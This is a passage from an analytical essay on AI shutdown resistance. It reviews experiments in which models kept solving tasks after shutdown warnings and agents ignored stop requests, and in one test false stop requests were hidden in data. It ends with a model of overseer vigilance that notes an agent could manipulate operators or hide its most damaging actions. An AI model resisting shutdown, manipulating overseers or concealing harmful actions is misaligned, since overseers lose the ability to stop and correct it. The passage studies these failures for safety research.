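Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance at the time. They had thirteen models solve a series of math problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

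These first figures are a poor measure of obedience, because the models were told to finish the problems and had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they explained that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

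Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined a similar environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, under which the model complied only if its very next action was to run the command. Over 1,000 runs for each set of instructions, it complied

- 7% of the time with no instruction about shutdown,
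- 84% of the time when told in advance to allow it, and
- 100% of the time when told that shutdown came before everything else and that it should keep running the command.

The model had sometimes failed to run the command because it thought it could accept the shutdown by doing nothing, so some of its apparent disobedience was a failed attempt to obey. Thorstad attributes the improvement to the explanation of how to comply, but the new instructions also specified which order took priority, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

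The result also held for o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each, and for all three models when the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. One commenter on their post objects that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning just as the theory predicts. The comment fairly describes the argument that Soares and colleagues made.

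How widely a remedy works depends partly on why the model resisted. A sentence that resolves one conflict between instructions may not resolve another, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording is reliable elsewhere. Even in their environment, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Interrupting agents at work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) extends such tests to a wider range of work. The researchers take a recording of an AI agent working on a task, cut it off at some point, insert a request to stop, and have a model continue from there. The recordings come from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with AI assistants. The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each source, with six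 kinds of request at ten points, for 63,000 tests in total.

The model can check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its operator. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench, including smaller experiments without a signature check. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a false request to stop in a file or other data that the model read during its task, so the correct response was to continue.

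| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Stopped for a hidden false request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
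| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The formal models leave out the problem in the last two columns. In a shutdown problem, H is the overseer's request by definition, but a language model has to work out from a piece of text whether its overseer wrote it. Without a way to check, a model that rejects doubtful requests will ignore real ones, and a model that accepts them will let strangers switch it off. The definition of obedience counts only ignoring a real request as a failure.

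On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain all of them. In some cases the model put its task first. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1% towards the end of SWE-bench tasks. Other failures look more like confusion about the procedure. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

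The tests measure the agent's decision (D2), not whether shutdown follows (S). Biyani and colleagues block the model's commands and record its reply, so they would not detect a helper program that kept running. The mathematics experiments, by contrast, let models interfere with the shutdown script.

A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Two other language models judged the benchmark transcripts to be at least 95% likely, on average, to be evaluations. They gave SWE-chat 79%, close to the 81% for real conversations.

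None of these results is evidence about how vigilant overseers are, because the shutdown request always arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant.

### When is near-vigilance enough?

The theorems require vigilance with probability one, so strictly speaking, their guarantee doesn't apply to overseers like the people in these experiments. But a measured error rate can still help estimate how much an imperfect overseer loses, when combined with the size of the harm.

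Suppose an overseer misses 2% of harmful runs, and each missed run costs 100. They lose 0.02 × 100 = 2 per harmful run on average. If one run in twenty is harmful, each good run is worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0, the agent is worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85

per run, so the overseer does well to use it. If a missed run costs 10,000, the loss per harmful run is 200 and the average falls to 0.95 − 10 = −9.05. The overseer would do better to leave the agent switched off. The break-even cost is 950, so the size of the harm decides whether a 2% miss rate is good enough.

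A harmful run continues if the overseer misses it, or if they ask the agent to stop and it ignores them. If the overseer misses 2% of harmful runs and the agent ignores 0.3% of requests to stop, as GPT-5.6-Sol did on Terminal-Bench, about 2.3% of harmful runs continue. If the agent ignores 11.7% of requests, as Qwen did, about 13.5% continue. But if the overseer misses 41% of harmful runs, roughly the lowest rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers about the passages, 41% continue even when the agent is perfectly obedient. These rates come from very different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that with the most compliant models, the overseer may now be more likely to fail than the agent.

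Averages can also hide how risk builds up over repeated runs. If misses are independent, an overseer who misses 2% of harmful runs has a 64% chance of missing at least one of fifty harmful runs (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). That is tolerable if each miss can be repaired, but not if one miss is enough to end the overseer's control.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer is as likely to miss a mild case as a severe one. Suppose that of 100 harmful runs, 98 would each cause a loss of 50 and two would each cause a loss of 2,550, so the average is still 100. An overseer who misses two runs at random loses an average of 2 per harmful run, as before, but one who misses the two worst loses 51. An agent that hides only its most damaging actions could produce the second result without changing the measured error rate.
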